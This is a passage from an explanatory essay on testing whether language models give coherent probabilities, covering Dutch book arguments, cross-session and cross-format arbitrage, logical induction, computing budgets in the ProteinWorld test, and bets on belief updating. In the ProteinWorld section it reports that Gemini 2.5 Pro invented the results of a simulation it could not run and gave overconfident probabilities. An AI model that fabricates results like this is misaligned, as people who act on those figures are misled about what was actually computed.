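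A developer can also reduce the clashes without giving sessions a shared memory. Paleka and colleagues did this with the forecaster mentioned earlier, which adjusts its answers to make them consistent. One version, built on GPT-4o-mini, adjusted its answer to each question using the question's negation and a paraphrase. After four rounds, the share of failed negation checks fell from 43% to 6%, and the share of failed paraphrase checks from 27% to 2%. The adjustment takes extra calls to the model for every forecast, but because it is possible, a lack of shared memory doesn't fully excuse the clashes.

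### Notes that may or may not be evidence

The evaluator may also know why a piece of text is in the prompt when the model doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar added to the prompt an "additional note from the person requesting this forecast", using one of seven remarks chosen because they arguably shouldn't affect the forecast. The model had to judge whether the person meant the remark as information. Six of the seven notes significantly raised the arbitrage profit, some of them roughly tenfold. The exception was a note about enjoying gambling.

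Language models respond to how information reaches them, which is often reasonable. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Jhang gave models a new fact introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". The hearsay version moved their probabilities less in 13 of 15 model set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A careful person would also discount an anonymous report. More oddly, some models moved in the wrong direction more often when the fact was hearsay.

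An evaluator can fairly fault a model for changing its price after reading a note only if the note gives no evidence about the outcome. But the evaluator can fault the model for prices that have become inconsistent with each other as long as the note means the same thing in every session. For example, a person who is "pretty scared" about a stock may have heard bad news, so a model could reasonably raise its price for a large fall. But it should then also lower its price for "no large fall" in the session that asks about that.

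The note "my gut says the probability is around 70%" fails even this weaker requirement. It comes just before the question, so "the probability" refers to a different event each time. In one session the person gives around 70% to a return below −1, and in another around 70% to a return that is not below −1. The two sessions therefore contain contradictory evidence, but only the evaluator sees both.

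Suppose a model starts with coherent prices for the four ranges of returns and moves each one a tenth of the way towards a user's guess of 0.70. The four prices now add up to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.18. A tester can sell the model all four tickets for 1.18 and pay out 1, for a profit of 0.18, or 0.045 per unit staked. GPT-OSS-120B's average without any note was 0.002. A model that gives a little weight to each user's guess would look more than twenty times as incoherent, even though none of its answers was unreasonable on its own. A fairer test would tie the guess to one event, such as a return below −1, and repeat the sentence stating it word for word in all 14 sessions.

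The note "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" may have the same flaw, since "this" could mean either the stock or the event in the question. This note and the gut note produced the two largest increases, which the shifting meaning could plausibly help explain, though nobody has tested that.

| Note from the user | Fair test of whether prices stay coherent? | Fair test of whether prices stay the same? |
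|---|---|---|
| Had coffee this morning | Yes | Yes |
| Phone battery is at 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Loves gambling and big risks | Yes | Doubtful: it may hint at the kind of stock |
| Has 10% of savings in the company | Yes | Doubtful: an investor may know something |
| Is scared about what the stock might do | Yes | No |
| Feels optimistic about "this" | Only if "this" clearly means the stock | No |
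| Gut says about 70% | No | No |

The coffee and battery notes still raised incoherence, and neither explanation applies to them, so they are the best evidence in this experiment that irrelevant text disturbs GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts.

Evaluators can make tests with other kinds of notes fair by telling the model what they know about the notes. In the study with the character sketches, Jhang also asked for factual quantities after showing the model a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some prompts said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and others said it came from a reliable source. On a scale from 0 (the number had no effect) to 1 (the answer moved fully with the number), Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 for the random numbers and GPT-OSS-120B about 0.04. Qwen's score is clear evidence of a fault, because the model had no good reason to follow a number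 it was told was random.

Opinions need a different control, because they usually are evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured a model's probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion stated by the user. They treat the extra movement between the last two as deference to the user. For GPT-4o-mini, the average changes would take a probability of 50% to about 58% after the third person's opinion and to about 60% after the user's. Most of that movement did not depend on the opinion being the user's, so an evaluator who counted all of it as a fault would judge the model much too harshly. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the corresponding figures are 48% and 63%, so an ordinary response to evidence doesn't explain the shift. The control is imperfect, because a user may know more about the situation than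 a stranger does.

### One claim in two styles

The third rule in Filbry and colleagues' test requires two wordings of one event to have the same price, which is stricter than coherence within a session. Dragonevskiy calls this rule the "law of one price" and applies it to languages and answer formats as well as wordings. He also proves that a model can violate the law because the model predicts its training text perfectly.

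His example has two authors who write equal amounts of text. Author 1 always asserts some claim and author 2 always denies it. They also tend to write in different styles. Say author 1 writes formally 80% of the time and author 2 only 20% of the time. If a text is formal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that author 1 wrote it:

(½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8.

A model that predicts this text as well as possible therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. Within each style it is coherent, because its probabilities for the claim and its opposite add up to 1. But a tester can buy a ticket on the claim for 0.2 in the informal style and sell it back for 0.8 in the formal style. The payouts cancel, so the tester keeps 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2,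 the price gap is ρ. More data or a larger model won't close the gap, since the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so one could object that the model does nothing wrong by letting style affect its probabilities. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is correct for the training text, but he replies that users freely choose the language and format of their questions, and that this choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. The deployer knows that the formats are meant to be equivalent, but ordinary training on text never involves comparing the same claim in two formats, so it does not reward the model for treating them alike.

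This reply is convincing about what a deployed model should do, but it doesn't show that the original model reasoned badly. The model was right to give 0.8 as the probability that the writer of the text would assert the claim, but the ticket's payout depends on whether the claim is true. The evaluator also has to be sure that changing a question's style doesn't change its meaning. Someone who writes "colour" is more likely to mean soccer by "football", so a question's spelling can be a good reason to change the answer.

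Dragonevskiy's measurements fit the theorem, but he notes that matching its pattern doesn't test it. He asked small models about the same propositions in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. Betting between the formats gave an average profit of 0.151 per unit staked against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 against one with 3 billion and 0.064 against one with 7 billion. Within a single format, the median incoherence was at most 0.024 for these models, although there were larger failures on negations. The formats differ in language as well as layout, so weaker Russian could explain part of the gap between them.

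His training experiments are more informative because they include the comparison that ordinary training lacks. When he penalised the 1.5-billion-parameter model for exploitable prices, including different prices for the same claim in the two formats, the average profit available from differences between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 after training on the task alone. Factual accuracy was about the same. Training the model towards correct probabilities without the penalty left the profit at 0.137. A developer can therefore train a model to price claims more consistently across formats, at least those used in training.

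### Which score to use

Testing a model in separate sessions exaggerates how badly it reasons. Gemma was exploitable in only one scenario out of 30 when it could see its earlier answers, so its failures across chats are poor evidence that it doesn't understand negation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can apply the rules of probability to information it can see should use the single-session score. A single-session test also satisfies the strict reading of the equal-information condition, because the model can see every price the evaluator uses.

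Users, however, use the model in separate sessions. Suppose a shipping company reroutes its vessels if the risk of a blockade of Taiwan is above 25%. An employee who asks Gemini about a blockade gets 35% and reroutes the vessels. A colleague who asks about the chance of no blockade gets 88%, which implies a risk of 12%, and doesn't reroute them. The decision depends on how the question was worded, and neither employee can tell. The cross-session score measures how often such contradictions can happen. The model's lack of access to its other answers is no reason to discount the score, because the model also lacks that access when the company uses it. If a product carries memory from one chat to the next, the evaluator should leave the memory on.

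## When finding the inconsistency takes proof or computation the model lacks

An evaluator asks a model without a calculator for the probability that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. The model answers 0.1, which seems right, since there are ten digits and it has no reason to favour any of them. But the evaluator has already computed the digit, and trades with the model at a price of 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is a 7. If it is, the evaluator buys the ticket and gains 0.9. If it isn't, the evaluator sells the model the ticket and keeps the 0.1.

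The digits of pi, unlike the result of the covered coin, could not have been different. So the evaluator wins in every logically possible outcome, as with the ticket on Fermat's Last Theorem, and the bet meets the definition of a Dutch book. That definition alone doesn't exclude an evaluator whose extra knowledge is mathematical.

Such a test can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the evaluator repeats the bet on many remote digits, a tenth of which are 7s. A model that prices every ticket at 0.1 loses 0.9 on a tenth of them and 0.1 on the rest, or 0.18 on average. A model that is certain no digit is ever a 7 would price every ticket at 0. It would lose 1 on a tenth of them and nothing on the rest, or 0.10 on average.

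### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does not allow a coherent reasoner to assign a probability of 0.1 to a claim about a particular digit of pi. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a mathematical truth follows from anything, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this requirement to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth, including every consequence of what one already knows.

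In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory of personal probability only by computing that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize (quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics*, 2019). The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general.

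One response is to use a weaker standard of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the axioms of probability usually require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, which are true because of how they use words such as "and", "or" and "not". "It will rain or it won't" is one of these truths, but facts about the digits of pi are not, so assigning a probability of 0.1 to a claim about the digit is coherent by this standard.

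Even the weaker standard is too demanding for a real system, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of unrelated claims. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program had only four columns, one for each range of returns. A program for fifty unrelated yes-or-no claims would have 2⁵⁰ columns, more than a quadrillion. Some methods avoid writing out every column, but checking coherence is still NP-complete.

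NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

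*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that checking coherence is the same problem as probabilistic satisfiability, which means deciding whether any probability distribution fits the probabilities given to a list of formulas. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) outlines why this is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because coherent probabilities always fit some distribution over a small number of outcomes, and a computer can check that distribution quickly. It is also as hard as any problem in NP. When every probability is 1, checking coherence means deciding whether all the formulas can be true together, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

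Incoherent prices do not, in general, have a short proof of this kind. An evaluator may find a set of bets that appears to lose in every outcome, but confirming that it does can require checking an enormous number of outcomes. Any person or machine that prices enough claims will probably be incoherent somewhere, and a tester with enough computing power could find where.

### Limiting the tester's computing power

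Instead of asking a reasoner to withstand every possible tester, one can limit the testers. Hacking and, later, the philosopher Ellery Eells called for weaker Dutch book conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, worked out a precise one, which they call the logical induction criterion. It works as follows:

1. Each day, the reasoner publishes prices for claims in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. It can revise them the next day.
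2. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved claims. An outcome still counts as possible on day *n* if it doesn't contradict that day's list by propositional logic.
3. A trader sees all the prices up to day *n* and decides what to buy and sell. It must work out its strategy for the day in a number of steps polynomial in *n*.
4. The trader exploits the reasoner if its holdings never fall below some fixed value in any outcome that is possible at the time, but their value has no upper limit.
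5. The reasoner meets the criterion if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the theorem-prover proves this claim on some day *t*, the trader might lose everything it has paid, at most 0.5*t*. From then on, every ticket is worth 1, so the trader's gains grow by 0.5 a day without limit. The reasoner therefore fails the criterion. It would have passed if it had raised its price towards 1 once the proof appeared.

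The second step lets the list of outcomes depend on what anyone has proved so far. In another of their examples, a trader buys ten tickets on one claim at 0.20 and ten on another at 0.30, for a total of 5. At first, the trader could lose all 5, because both claims might be false. Then the theorem-prover shows that at least one of them is true. The tickets are now worth at least 10, although nobody knows which claim is true. In the linear program, the proof deletes the column for the outcome where both claims are false, for both sides at once.

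The criterion is much more lenient than the omniscient tester about a single digit of pi. Someone who has computed the trillionth digit gains at most 0.9 from one ticket, and only unlimited gains violate the criterion. For a series of digits, whether the reasoner violates it depends on how hard the digits are to compute. A polynomial-time trader can compute the *n*th digit on day *n*, so it could exploit a reasoner who always prices the claim that this digit is a 7 at 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for a trader to compute the digits in time. They prove that if there is no efficient way to predict these digits, the reasoner's price for a 7 must approach 0.1 over successive digits. The criterion thus requires a price that an omniscient tester would penalise.

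They also prove that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, and that its prices become fully coherent in the limit. But they describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An evaluator also can't use the criterion directly as a test. A trader's gains over any finite number of days are finite, so no finite record of a model's prices can violate it.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of polynomial time is also somewhat arbitrary. A follow-up post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, shows that a reasoner that withstands polynomial-time traders also withstands exponential-time traders if they can trade only on certain days, spaced further and further apart. The spacing gives the reasoner extra thinking time, which can make up for the tester's extra computing power.

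### Limiting the number of claims

Dragonevskiy proposes a limit that an evaluator can apply to a finite set of answers. The evaluator may combine at most *k* claims in one set of bets, and a rule from a list fixed beforehand must connect those claims. With *k* = 2, the evaluator can check a claim against its negation, as with the two rain tickets, and *k* = 3 also allows checking whether comparisons are consistent with each other.

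Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Ann is taller than Bob", 0.9 to "Bob is taller than Cy" and 0.5 to "Ann is taller than Cy". Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three together are not. The first two claims are both true with probability at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and together they imply the third, so the third should also have a probability of at least 0.8. A tester can exploit this with tickets that each pay 1 if a claim is true. The tester sells the model tickets on the first two claims for a total of 1.80 and buys a ticket on the third for 0.50, which leaves 1.30. The tester then pays out at most 1 more than the third ticket brings in, so the guaranteed profit is 0.30, or 0.10 per unit staked.

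For any fixed *k*, this check takes time polynomial in the number of claims. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can easily check. The guaranteed profit never falls as *k* rises, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when the tester may combine all the claims.

The list of allowed rules matters as much as the limit on the number of claims. "The trillionth digit of pi is a 7" is a single claim, so that limit wouldn't stop a tester who knows the digit from using it against the system. Allowing only simple rules, such as negation and transitivity, would. The rules must also match what people mean by the words. Dragonevskiy found median profits of about 0.35 to 0.50 on "if" statements but treated these results as exploratory because people don't use "if" exactly as formal logic does.

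A test with a small *k* can also miss easy mistakes. Suppose eleven people stand in a row, and a model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of the ten claims that one person is taller than the next. To be coherent, it must then give a probability of at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the claim that the first person is taller than the last. If it says 0.3, the tester needs all eleven tickets to guarantee a profit, although the model could find the inconsistency by adding ten small numbers. *k* is therefore only a rough guide to how much thinking a check requires.

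Dragonevskiy also read each price from the first token (a word or part of a word) of the model's answer, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. His scores therefore measure a model's immediate judgments, and the same model might do better if it could work through the question.

### ProteinWorld: the same facts, different computing budgets

Filbry and colleagues measured how much difference that makes. They built a test called ProteinWorld, in which a model must identify an unknown protein from experimental results. The proteins, their attributes and the experiments are fictional, and a program draws the numbers at random, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. Each of the five worlds in the main test had eight classes of protein, eight attributes and six experiments.

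The prompt gives the model the starting probability of each protein, the distribution of attributes for each one, the way each experiment depends on the attributes, and the results so far. The model must state a new probability for each protein. A separate program calculates the reference answer using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each protein's starting probability by the probability of the observed results for that protein, then rescales the products to add up to 1. A formula gives the exact answer in the simple version, but no such formula exists for the hard version, so the program estimates the answer by simulating random proteins many times. The program uses only information that the model also has, so its only advantage is in computation.

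In one simple example with four equally likely proteins, an experiment measured an attribute at −1.4657. This value is fairly typical of Xylocorein, unusual for Nebulase and almost impossible for the other two. The exact probabilities are 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. These add up to 1, so a tester who saw only the model's probabilities would find nothing wrong. They conflict with the numbers in the prompt, but showing this takes several steps of arithmetic. When the model could reason first, it gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033.

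The full results followed the same pattern. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested came close to the reference answers, even in the simple version. Three of them could also be run with reasoning, and they then came very close, regardless of how many experiments they were shown. Most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model reached its text limit before finishing.

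Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. These are the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one example, again with four equally likely proteins:

| What Gemini could use | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |
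| (Reference answer) | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that together had a probability of 0.42. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came close to the reference answer. Across the whole hard test, the ability to run code brought its errors close to zero.

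An evaluator who ran only the first test might conclude that Gemini doesn't understand how to update on evidence. The later test shows that it could set up the problem correctly but lacked a way to do the calculation. Which calculations are hard will differ from model to model, and newer models may manage more of them without code.

### Stating both budgets

An evaluator should therefore report the computing budget of both sides along with the score. The model's budget includes the length of reasoning allowed, the tools and the number of attempts. The evaluator's includes the number of claims in each set of bets, the list of rules and any calculation done in advance. The evaluator should then use only relations between claims that the model could verify within its budget, and can identify these by asking the model about them directly. If a model reliably answers that Ann must be taller than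 Cy in the example above, the evaluator can fairly hold it to that relation when it gives prices.

Some relations are much easier to verify than to find. Suppose an evaluator multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers, shows the model the product and asks for the probability that the smaller prime ends in a 7. A large prime can end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so 0.25 is a sensible answer. A model with a calculator could quickly confirm the two factors if it saw them, but no known method would let it find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The evaluator should therefore show the model the factors and ask for the probability again, and count a wrong answer against the model only then. Showing the answer doesn't help with the trillionth digit of pi, because a model without a calculator would have to take the evaluator's word for it.

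This rule doesn't excuse a model that answers carelessly, because the budget includes everything the model was allowed to use, whether or not it used it. Gemma's answer of 0.643 is excusable with reasoning switched off, but the same answer would have been a mistake if reasoning had been available. The rule also doesn't excuse a model that runs out of tokens through poor planning, such as rechecking answers that are already correct. Filbry and colleagues found that models often used thousands of tokens this way.

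Limited computation also doesn't justify confidence. Gemini couldn't have worked out the reference answer without code, but it could have avoided giving Somatoplexin a probability of 0.847 based on a simulation it never ran. Filbry and colleagues measure errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and rises steeply when a model gives very little probability to something likely. Gemini's answer has a divergence of about 1.07 from the reference. If it had ignored the experiments and left all four proteins at 0.25, the divergence would have been only 0.04. A model that can't compute remote digits of pi should likewise not give 0.9 to any value for one of them. An evaluator can test for this without knowing the digits, by asking for the probability that a particular digit is 0, 1 and so on up to 9, and checking that the ten probabilities add up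 to 1. That check would miss a model that gives 0.9 to a favourite value and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the others, but comparing its favourites with the real digits would show that they are right only about a tenth of the time.

Under this rule, the verdict depends on the budget the evaluator chooses, so a developer could choose a small one to make a model's errors look excusable. Testing the model at several budgets, as Filbry and colleagues did, makes this harder. One of those budgets should match what users will have, because someone who acts on a wrong probability loses just as much whether or not the model had a calculator.

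## Tests of belief change, and evaluators who can reset, copy or predict the model

Andrews and Sarkar's bets all use prices that hold at the same time. An evaluator can also test how a model changes its probabilities in response to new evidence, by trading with it before and after the evidence arrives. Knowing an outcome doesn't help the evaluator make a Dutch book at a single moment, but it can guarantee them a profit from trades at two different times, even if the model updates perfectly.

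### Lewis's bets

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a drug will pass its trial (E), and 0.8 that the regulator will approve the drug (H) if it passes. Under the standard rule for updating, a model that learns only E should move its probability for H to 0.8, but this model will move to 0.6.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a set of bets against anyone who plans to break this rule, and Paul Teller first reported them in 1973. The bets include a conditional ticket on H, which costs 0.80 and pays 1 if the drug passes its trial and the regulator approves it. If the drug fails the trial, the buyer gets the 0.80 back. The tester can build this ticket from two ordinary ones that the model prices at 0.40 each. One pays 1 if both E and H happen, and the other pays 0.80 if E doesn't happen.

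Before the trial ends, the tester sells the model the conditional ticket for 0.80 and a second ticket for 0.10. The second ticket pays 0.20 if the drug passes, so 0.10 is a fair price if the probability of passing is 0.5. If the drug passes, the tester buys the conditional ticket back at the model's new price of 0.60.

| Tester's receipts and payments | Drug passes | Drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the conditional ticket | +0.80 | +0.80 |
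| Sells the ticket on E | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Buys back or refunds the conditional ticket | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Pays out on the ticket on E | −0.20 | 0 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The model loses 0.10 whether or not the drug passes and whatever the regulator decides. In general, the tester gains the gap between the two probabilities for H, multiplied by the probability of E.

The tester doesn't need to know anything about the drug, but does need to know how the model will update. If the tester expects 0.6 and the model moves to 0.8 instead, the tester loses 0.10 when the drug passes. For this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the argument shows at most that you shouldn't plan to update in some other way, not that you must have a plan.

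People rarely have such definite plans, but an evaluator can easily find out what a language model's plan is. Before anyone knows the trial's result, the evaluator opens a separate session, adds the sentence "the drug has passed its trial" to the prompt and asks for the probability of approval.

### Sure losses for a model that updates correctly

Suppose a model that follows the rule will give approval a probability of 0.8 if the drug passes its trial and 0.2 if it fails, so its present probability is 0.5. A tester has seen the trial's result early. If the drug passed, the tester can buy a ticket on approval from the model at 0.50 and sell it back at 0.80 after the announcement. If the drug failed, the tester can sell the model a ticket at 0.50 and buy it back at 0.20. The tester gains 0.30 either way, as an insider trader would.

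A tester can also cheat later on. Suppose the tester sells the model the conditional ticket for 0.80, the drug passes, and the tester then secretly learns the regulator's decision. If the regulator has approved the drug, the tester buys the ticket back for 0.80 and breaks even. If the regulator has rejected it, the tester doesn't offer to buy the ticket back and keeps the 0.80. The tester can guarantee a profit by also selling the model a second ticket at the start, which pays 0.80 if the drug passes and the regulator rejects it. The model gives this a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it pays 0.08 for the ticket, and the tester ends up 0.08 ahead in every outcome.

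When bets are placed at different times, a loss in every outcome is not enough to show a fault. The evaluator should write down the whole betting plan before the first trade, including which bets to offer after each possible piece of news. Later bets may depend only on news that the model has also received.

The model also needs to know how the tester chooses what to tell it. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The tester will open door 1 or door 3, whichever is empty, choosing at random if both are. The model doesn't know this rule. Whichever door the tester opens, the model is told only that the prize isn't there, and it raises its probability for door 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. The tester can buy a ticket on door 2 from the model at 1/3 before opening a door and sell it back at 1/2 afterwards, for a guaranteed gain of 1/6.

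This model updated by conditional probability on exactly what it was told. But the two possible messages, "not door 3" and "not door 1", are both true when the prize is behind door 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Gallow showed that someone who updates by conditional probability can face a sure loss when possible pieces of evidence overlap in this way. If the tester had explained the rule, the model could have updated on the fact that the tester opened door 3 rather than door 1, and kept its price at 1/3. Lewis's bets on the drug avoid the problem because the model will learn either that the drug passed or that it failed, and these can't both be true.

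### Clever bookies and unreliable future selves

Even a bookie with no extra knowledge can sometimes guarantee a profit from someone sensible. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a person has just taken a drug that will make them believe, an hour from now, that they can fly. Suppose they now give being able to fly a probability of 0.01 and expect to give it 0.90 in an hour. A bookie can buy a ticket from them for 0.01 that pays 1 if they can fly, then sell it back in an hour for 0.90. The person can foresee this loss, but raising their probability now to avoid it would be absurd.

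They violate a principle called Reflection, which requires that if you suppose you will later give something a probability of *r*, you give it *r* now on that supposition. Bas van Fraassen defended the principle with bets much like Lewis's. Christensen replied that bets made at different times do not reveal the kind of inconsistency that bets at a single time do, since a bookie could make the same profit from two people who disagree, even if neither is irrational.

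The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this reply would also defeat Lewis's argument for updating by conditional probability. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) offers a way to keep Lewis's argument while rejecting the one for Reflection. It traces the supposed sure loss from violating Reflection to "dubious infallibility assumptions". Without those assumptions, someone who follows a different updating rule is still exposed to a sure loss, but someone who obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditional probability is not, even if they distrust their future beliefs.

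Forgetting causes a similar problem. William Talbott gives the example of a person who is nearly certain that they had spaghetti last night. They know that in a year they will have forgotten and will give it a probability of only 0.1, because they eat spaghetti about one night in ten. The same thing happens when a language model reads a report in one session and answers without it in another. A tester who trades on the difference between the model's two probabilities has measured lost information, not bad updating. To test updating, the evaluator should keep everything from the first prompt in the second one and add only the new evidence.

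A developer can also change a model's beliefs in ways that aren't learning. If a model knows that its developer is about to train it on documents containing a false claim, it can expect its successor to believe the claim even though it doesn't believe the claim now. Lewis's bets would then penalize the model for correctly predicting what its successor will believe.

### Comparing present predictions with expected later ones

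In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure faults in updating without waiting for real events. They treat a model and its method of updating as one procedure. The procedure is coherent if its present prediction equals the average of its possible later predictions, each weighted by the model's own probability for the news that would produce it.

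Suppose the model prices approval at 0.5 now, and will move to 0.6 if the drug passes and 0.2 if it fails. It gives each result a probability of 0.5, so its expected later probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A tester can exploit the gap in three trades:

1. The tester sells the model a ticket on approval for 0.50.
2. The tester pays the model 0.40 for a promise to hand over, when the trial ends, an amount equal to its new price for that ticket.
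3. When the trial ends, the model hands over this amount, and the tester uses it to buy a ticket on approval from the model.

The two tickets on approval cancel, and the model has lost 0.10 whatever happens.

Reason and colleagues also work out the largest share of its money that the model can be certain to lose. This depends on the total variation distance, *D*, which is the largest difference between the two predictions in the probability of any event. Here *D* is 0.1. Suppose the model starts with 1, and must always hold enough money to cover the largest possible payouts on what it has sold. If the tester makes the trades above with *α* tickets, the model has 1 − *αD* left after the first two trades and may have to pay out up to *α*. So *α* can be at most 1/(1 + *D*), and the loss can be at most

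*D*/(1 + *D*) = 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091.

They prove that no other set of bets at the model's prices can guarantee more.

The expected later probability can equal the present one even when the model updates badly. For example, a model might now give approval a probability of 0.5, and 0.8 given a pass. If it moved to 0.6 after a pass and 0.4 after a failure, its expected later probability would still be 0.5, but it would lose 0.10 to Lewis's bets. The evaluator can catch this by running the same check on "the drug passes and the regulator approves it", which has a present probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 but an expected later probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Reason and colleagues stress that coherence in their sense is local, so a model that passes the check for one target and one kind of news may fail it for others.

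The size of the gap alone can mislead, because a model whose probabilities move a lot in response to evidence has more room for error. Reason and colleagues therefore calculate an incoherence ratio, which is the squared average shift divided by the variance of the shifts. Suppose the model's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a pass and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after a failure. The average shift is −0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. A ratio of zero means the shifts cancel on average, as they should. For predictions with many possible values, the same calculation uses a more general distance between distributions.

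To estimate the ratio, the evaluator draws imaginary news from the model's own predictions, updates the model on it, records the new prediction and starts again from the original model. The evaluator never uses real results, so knowledge of them cannot affect the score. Using real news would confuse incoherent updating with wrong predictions about the news. Suppose a model updates correctly, to 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a failure, but 90% of such drugs pass in reality. Its later probabilities would average 0.74, far from its current 0.5. The model would look incoherent, even though its only mistake was about how often drugs pass.

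Reason and colleagues ran their experiments on statistical and machine learning models, not on language models. Methods that update exactly by Bayes' rule had ratios indistinguishable from zero. On eight real datasets, the median ratio was below 0.01 for logistic regression but 0.71 for BART, which adds up many small decision trees. BART has a Bayesian design, so a model's design does not guarantee coherence.

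Accurate predictions did not guarantee coherence either. One of two versions of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification dataset its ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate. In another case, re-estimating a model's settings at each update made it slightly incoherent. Its predictions before the update were identical to those of the exact method, so no test of its prices at that point could have found the fault.

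Reason and colleagues then tested whether incoherence affects decisions. Some programs choose which data to collect next by predicting how much each option would reduce their uncertainty. Two standard formulas for this prediction always agree if the model is coherent. For eight approximate models in 1,000 simulated environments, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with higher incoherence ratios tended to have more distorted scores for the options (rank correlation 0.73). But the ratio did not predict how much harm a changed decision did. That depended on the model's accuracy.

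Falck, Wang and Holmes found in 2024 that language models learning from examples in a prompt also violate the rule that a model's current prediction should match its expected later prediction. An evaluator could apply the new measure to a language model by having it write the next observation, adding that observation to the prompt and asking for the probability again. This would take many calls to the model. The ratios would be comparable only between models tested on the same problem, because a single method's ratio varied considerably between datasets.

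### Resetting the model

An evaluator can restart a language model with no memory of an earlier session, and so can turn the philosophers' thought experiment called Sleeping Beauty into an actual test. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and somebody flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

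In the version for a language model, the model has one session if a coin lands heads and two sessions, with no shared memory, if it lands tails. The model knows these rules and gives heads a probability of 0.5 throughout. Before the flip, it pays 0.75 for a ticket that returns 1.50 if the coin lands tails. In each session after the flip, it pays 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if the coin landed heads.

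| Model's bets | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on tails, bought before the flip | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Ticket on heads, first session | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Ticket on heads, second session | No session | −0.50 |
| Total | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used bets like these to argue that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. If she bets at that probability, the tester cannot guarantee a profit by offering the same bet in every session.

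A better-informed tester can also exploit a model that moves from 1/2 to 1/3. The tester sells it a ticket on heads for 0.50 before the flip and buys the ticket back for 0.33 in the first session, for a sure gain of 0.17. This works only if the tester knows which session is first and the model doesn't. If the tester had to make the same offer in every session, they would buy two tickets after tails and lose 0.17. Hitchcock therefore requires that the bookie know no more than Beauty, and imagines the bookie going through the same sleep and memory loss. An evaluator can meet this requirement with a program that makes the same offer in every session and has no access to the session number.

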